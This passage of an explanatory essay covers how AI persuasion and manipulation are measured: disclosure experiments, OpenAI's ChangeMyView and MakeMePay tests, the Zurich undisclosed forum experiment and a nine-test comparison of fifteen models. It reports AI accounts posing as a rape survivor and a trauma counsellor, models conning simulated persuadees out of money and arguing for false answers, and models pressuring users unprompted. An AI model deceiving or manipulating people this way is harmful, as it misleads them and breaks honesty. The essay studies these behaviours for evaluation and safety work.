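The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98 or 99 per cent of every group said afterwards. Seeing the instructions cut the rise roughly in half. People who saw them also argued back more in their own minds, felt colder towards the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

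These figures compare support before and after the conversation, because every group talked to a persuasive chatbot. Random assignment supports attributing the difference between the groups, about 6 or 7 points, to disclosure. The claim that disclosure halved the effect also assumes that support would not have risen without persuasion. If 2 points of each rise came from something else, disclosure would have cut the persuasive effect from 10.6 to 4.3 points, or by about 60 per cent.

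### Whether a shrinking effect is a sign of manipulation

If disclosure removes part of an effect, it is tempting to treat that part as manipulation. The share lost is easy to calculate:

share lost = 1 − (effect with disclosure / effect without disclosure) = 1 − 6.3/12.6 = 50%

The reasoning is that rational persuasion still works when the persuader's aims are known. If the council's accident figures give Maria a good reason to want a crossing, they should still do so after she learns that her neighbour is campaigning for one. If the neighbour's influence fades once she knows about the campaign, it depended on her not knowing. This fits accounts on which manipulation must be hidden, and it adds information about the process that the measured effect alone does not provide.

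But people have good reasons to discount an advocate. Someone who learns that a chatbot was told to argue for one side should suspect that it is leaving out evidence for the other, even if everything it says is true. An honest lawyer's arguments would also lose force with a listener who had taken the lawyer for a neutral expert and then learned otherwise. The chatbot in this experiment used facts and evidence, so the lost half of the effect may largely reflect such discounting. I think a defender of the test could rightly reply that hiding the goal was itself deceptive, because it kept people from making a reasonable adjustment, but this doesn't show that anything was wrong with the arguments.

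The wording of the disclosure may also have caused some of the loss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot. Reading that the chatbot had been told to hide something may have put them off, and that could make people distrust even a sound argument.

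The test would also miss a lot of manipulation. Maria's neighbour is openly asking for a signature, so disclosing that aim wouldn't make "you're the only one holding out" any less effective. False claims can survive disclosure too, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you doesn't tell you which of their figures are wrong. The 6.3 points that remained could therefore include the effects of manipulation or false claims.

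Accurate information about a persuader can make a false argument more persuasive. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot's last argument was always for a wrong answer, and the researchers randomised whether participants learned the correct answers after earlier conversations. Among people whose chatbot had been right four times in a row, this feedback raised the last argument's success rate from 38 to 67 per cent. Among those whose chatbot had always been wrong, it lowered the rate from 48 to 21 per cent. Participants sensibly used the chatbot's record to judge its last argument, although the record did not predict whether that argument was right.

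A shrinking effect is therefore better evidence of reliance on concealment than of manipulation in general. To get closer to manipulation, researchers could randomise the tactics and the disclosure together. Suppose they gave these results:

| Chatbot | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked evidence only | 10 points | 7 points | 30% |
| The same evidence with manipulative cues | 12 points | 5 points | 58% |

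The loss in the first row would estimate how much people discount any hidden advocate. The larger loss in the second would suggest that the cues had depended on people not recognising them. If both chatbots lost the same share, the loss would probably reflect distrust of hidden campaigns, whatever tactics they used.

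## AI systems scored by forum outcomes, judges and simulated persuadees

Randomised experiments on persuasion can need thousands of participants, which makes them hard to repeat for every new model. Developers and researchers therefore score models using effect-based labels that are easier to collect. These labels come from old forum posts, human raters and, increasingly, language models that simulate the audience.

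### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI built a test from ChangeMyView to help it decide whether new models were safe to release. As OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes it, the company collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, and prompted its models to answer the posts too. Human evaluators read each post with either human or AI arguments and graded how persuasive these were from 1 to 5. After collecting 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI calculated a percentile:

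AI percentile = probability that a random AI reply is rated above a random human reply

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th.

The percentile depends on the human replies as much as on the AI's. Suppose every AI reply gets a 3. If half the human replies get a 2 and the other half get a 4, the AI is at the 50th percentile. If all the human replies get a 2, the same AI replies are at the 100th percentile, although the evaluators still rated them as middling.

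It therefore matters which human replies OpenAI used, but its description is ambiguous. In its list of steps, OpenAI refers to "persuasive human responses", which could mean replies that won a delta, but it defines the percentile using a randomly selected human response. Outscoring 85 per cent of winning replies would be far more impressive than outscoring 85 per cent of all human replies.

Nobody in OpenAI's test has to change their mind, although OpenAI presents it as a direct measure of persuasiveness. The original posters don't judge the AI's replies, and the evaluators grade arguments about views they may never have held. The test therefore produces judgments of convincingness, which O'Keefe's review found to be a poor guide to a message's actual effect. The card doesn't reproduce the evaluators' custom rubric, so we can't tell whether they were supposed to check facts or mark down manipulation.

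These scores contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate both o1 and o3-mini "medium" for persuasion. Under its own rules, OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after safety measures.

### How OpenAI treats persuasion now

The test no longer decides whether OpenAI can release a model, because in April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks it must assess before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't fit its criteria. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

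Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets capability levels only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing before it. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, had added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework in September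 2025.

OpenAI's point about influence operations is reasonable, since a 1-to-5 grade for one forum reply reveals very little about a campaign run through thousands of accounts. However, a company that monitors its users' conversations can rarely see whether a reader's opinion changed. It has to recognise manipulation from the messages' content and senders, so it faces the same problems as tactic labels.

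### Undisclosed AI replies on the live forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies where real posters could award them deltas, a setting that OpenAI's test only imitates. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their summary of the results, covers November 2024 to March 2025. They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted.

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes how the system worked:

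1. A model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. The system wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. A model judge compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Replies that won a delta | Percentile among regular members | Percentile among experts |
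|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from their Reddit history | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus extra training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | | 2.7% | | |

These percentiles aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The Zurich researchers calculated a success rate for each member who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and checked how many of those members the AI beat. Members counted as experts if they had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

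The AI did far better than the average human reply in every condition, but part of the gap may come from how the two were compared. The system could choose each reply from up to 16 drafts, and most people presumably don't write that many. The researchers also dropped more than half of their posts because of deletions. If posters who delete their posts are less likely to award deltas, and the human baseline didn't exclude such posts too, the exclusions would favour the AI. Speed is a less likely explanation, because the results held when the researchers controlled for how soon each comment was posted.

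Personalisation made no clear difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap almost completely, at 13 to 25 per cent for the personalised condition and 12 to 23 per cent for the generic one. Surprisingly, the model trained on winning comments did about half as well as the others. This suggests that training on deltas may not be a good way to teach persuasion, but it isn't a clean test, because that condition used only a version of GPT-4o while the others used three models.

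The researchers didn't tell the forum about the experiment while it was running, but planned to disclose it afterwards. A university ethics committee had approved it, and the researchers checked every comment for harmful content. In spring 2025, after they disclosed the experiment, the forum's moderators made it public and complained to the university. The moderators reported that the AI accounts had posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the full study.

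All the deltas in this experiment therefore went to replies whose real author was hidden. An invented identity matters most when the reply depends on it, but a delta would record the same kind of success either way. A reader can assess an argument that a policy would cost too much without knowing that a machine wrote it. When an account claims to have survived an assault and describes what helped, the reader is relying on an experience that nobody had.

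The published rates don't separate replies with invented identities from the rest, so they can't show whether the lies helped. According to the researchers, forum members never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Annotators with a tactic checklist would have read the same text, so they would have had no better way to spot an invented life story.

### Replacing human judges and listeners

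In Zurich, a model chose the replies but people decided whether they worked. Fully automated tests use a model for that decision as well.

Pauli and colleagues had people judge which of two texts was more persuasive, then trained a small language model to predict these judgments. To evaluate an AI system, they have it rewrite a text to be more persuasive, and the small model estimates how much the rewrite improves on the original. A model trained this way will reproduce the tastes of the people whose judgments it learned from, including any preference for longer texts. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the effect of length from these scores, the ranking of AI systems hardly changed (its rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.93).

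A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge. This needs no training data, but researchers still have to check the model's verdicts against human ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in three tests but could compare it with human verdicts in only one, where the two agreed moderately well (kappa 0.62). An older judge, used in the original version of that test, reached 0.46 on the same human verdicts.

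A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. It can rate its support for a claim before and after a conversation, which imitates measured belief change, or it can take an action, such as handing over money. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the evaluated model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from GPT-4o, which has been given an imaginary $100. OpenAI found that o3-mini, tested before safety measures were added, got a payment in 79 per cent of conversations but collected only 9 per cent of the money, or about $11 per payment. The model's apparent success therefore depends on whether we count payments or dollars.

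### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If all these methods measured one general ability to persuade, they should rank AI systems in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked whether they do by adapting nine published tests to a common setup and running them on fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini simulated every persuadee.

| Test | What the model must do | What determines the score |
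|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | | |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the persuadee's stated intentions |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Change in the persuadee's rating |
| Rationale | Justify recommending one of two arguments from an IBM collection | A judge's comparison with a justification by GPT-4 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt |
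| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | A scorer trained on human comparisons |
| **Manipulation** | | |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the persuadee gives that answer |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Dollars received |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing | Whether it does |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Whether the other two adopt it |

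Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The main analysis excludes Mislead Debate because its results were unstable, probably due to a tight limit on message length. Rankings on the other eight tests had a mean correlation of 0.25.

Random noise in the scores could produce low agreement even if the tests measured the same thing. To estimate how well two tests would agree without noise, researchers divide their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

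corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability A × reliability B)

A test's reliability here is the agreement between rankings based on different halves of its items. For example, if two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, correcting for noise raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.25/√(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.29. Most of the real tests were more reliable than that, and even a generous correction raised the mean correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, so noise explains very little of the disagreement between tests.

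Most of the agreement between the tests came from the weaker models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the mean correlation was 0.00, which is awkward for regulators because they worry most about these models.

The rational persuasion tests had a fairly high mean correlation with one another, at 0.56. The three remaining manipulation tests had a mean correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational ones. This is thin evidence that rational persuasion is one skill and manipulation several, since the 0.03 is an average of just three correlations. Dementaviciute and colleagues also tried 18 ways of grouping the tests. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation had a p-value of 0.036 on its own, but 0.39 after they corrected for the number of groupings.

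The categories also classify each test by its goal, not by the methods the model uses. Benign Request counts as rational persuasion because the request is harmless, even though its prompt offers the model 15 manipulative strategies. A model could therefore score well on this test by making the persuadee feel guilty.

General capability accounts for some of the agreement between the persuasion tests. The researchers tested every model on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then combined the results into a capability score. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on Subjective Opinion, higher than the correlation between any two persuasion tests. When they removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, mean agreement across the eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. A high persuasion score may therefore partly reflect how well a model follows instructions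 and stays on topic.

### When a low score means the model refused

Several of the most capable models refused to manipulate, and the main analysis scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, even though OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) presents the game as a way to measure persuasive harm without breaking any of its models' policies. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B also refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refusals and empty responses, mean agreement between the tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

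That adjustment accounts only for open refusals. In False Claim, each model had to write 1,320 paragraphs, one for each combination of 120 questions and 11 persuasion strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model.

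The overall score mixes these two things:

score ≈ share of attempts made × success rate when attempting

GPT-5.6 Sol agreed to lie 36 per cent of the time and succeeded in 91 per cent of those attempts, so its overall score is 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33 per cent, assuming its corrections never led the persuadee to the false answer. A model that declined only 12 per cent of the time, the lowest share in the study, and had the median success rate of 63 per cent would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 55 per cent. The second model would look much more dangerous on this test, although GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more often when it agrees to lie.

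Across all fifteen models, those that more often declined to support the false claim scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.81). Counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim changed the ranking and raised the False Claim test's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The test's odd results had apparently come mostly from differences in how willing the models were to support the claim.

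The 91 per cent may still overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model in effect chose which claims to argue for. If it corrected the absurd claims and supported the plausible ones, its claims were easier to argue for than those of a model that supported nearly everything. It would be fairer to compare models only on claims they all argued for, but few such claims might be left when a model declines as often as Claude Fable 5.1 (84 per cent).

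A better option for developers is to test a model before its final safety training. For example, in OpenAI's political persuasion test, people chose the more persuasive of two short messages. The finished version of o1 refused the task, so OpenAI left it out of the results. An earlier version, without the safety measures, won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The refusals show how the finished model behaves, but the win rate is an estimate of how persuasive it might be if its safeguards failed.

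Neither figure measures how likely a model is to manipulate people when nobody has told it to. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues in which models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics that they would have refused to help with directly. A model that refuses to play a con artist may still pressure a user when its instructions only tell it to sell something. Researchers have to count manipulative cues in ordinary conversations to measure this tendency, as Google DeepMind's study did.

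### How closely simulated persuadees match people

The evidence on whether language models respond to arguments as people do is mixed. According to a review cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues, automated methods that score arguments tend to agree strongly with human judgments, but those that measure changes in belief or behaviour have a less consistent record. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), who developed the original version of Subjective Opinion, report in *Persuade Me if You Can* that the results of their simulated conversations align with human assessments from earlier studies.

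A simulation could rank persuaders correctly and still model individual listeners poorly. When Chen and colleagues had language models play original posters on ChangeMyView, the models barely agreed with the real posters and favoured a different kind of reply. An AI system optimised to persuade such models could learn habits that don't work on people.

Simulated persuadees also tend to give in too easily. In Benign Request, the persuadee accepted almost every request until it was instructed to resist. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had ten recent models try to reverse a simulated voter's attitudes. They counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, and success rates ranged from 82 to 99 per cent. Rates this high make it hard to distinguish strong persuaders from weak ones.

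In a companion test, the same ten models tried to influence a simulated voter's vote. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at changing votes. The published success rates for the two tests have a rank correlation of only about 0.1.

Liu and colleagues describe a "compliance-obedience bias" in simulated persuadees, which they trace to training that rewards models for pleasing users. To reduce it, they trained two persuadee models on records of how people with different personalities resist persuasion. The average change in opinion fell by about 60 per cent for the smaller model and by about half for the larger one. The persuaders stayed the same, so changing only the persuadee's training can cut a system's measured persuasiveness by more than half.

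The ranking of the persuaders also changed. OpenAI's o4-mini was the least effective of the eight persuaders on the smaller persuadee before the training and the third most effective afterwards. If human listeners are more like the retrained model, a test with the original model would have wrongly ranked o4-mini last.

Changing the model that plays the persuadee doesn't always change the rankings much. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests on a smaller set of items with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the persuadee, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But in Reduce Meat, GPT-4.1-mini played both an easily persuaded character and a stubborn one, and the models that did well with one tended to do slightly worse with the other (a rank correlation of −0.30). The personality a persuadee is instructed to have can evidently matter more than which model plays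 it.

Even if a simulated persuadee were realistic, its change of opinion wouldn't show whether manipulation or good argument had caused it. Liu and colleagues use one label for both, treating a significant change of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation".
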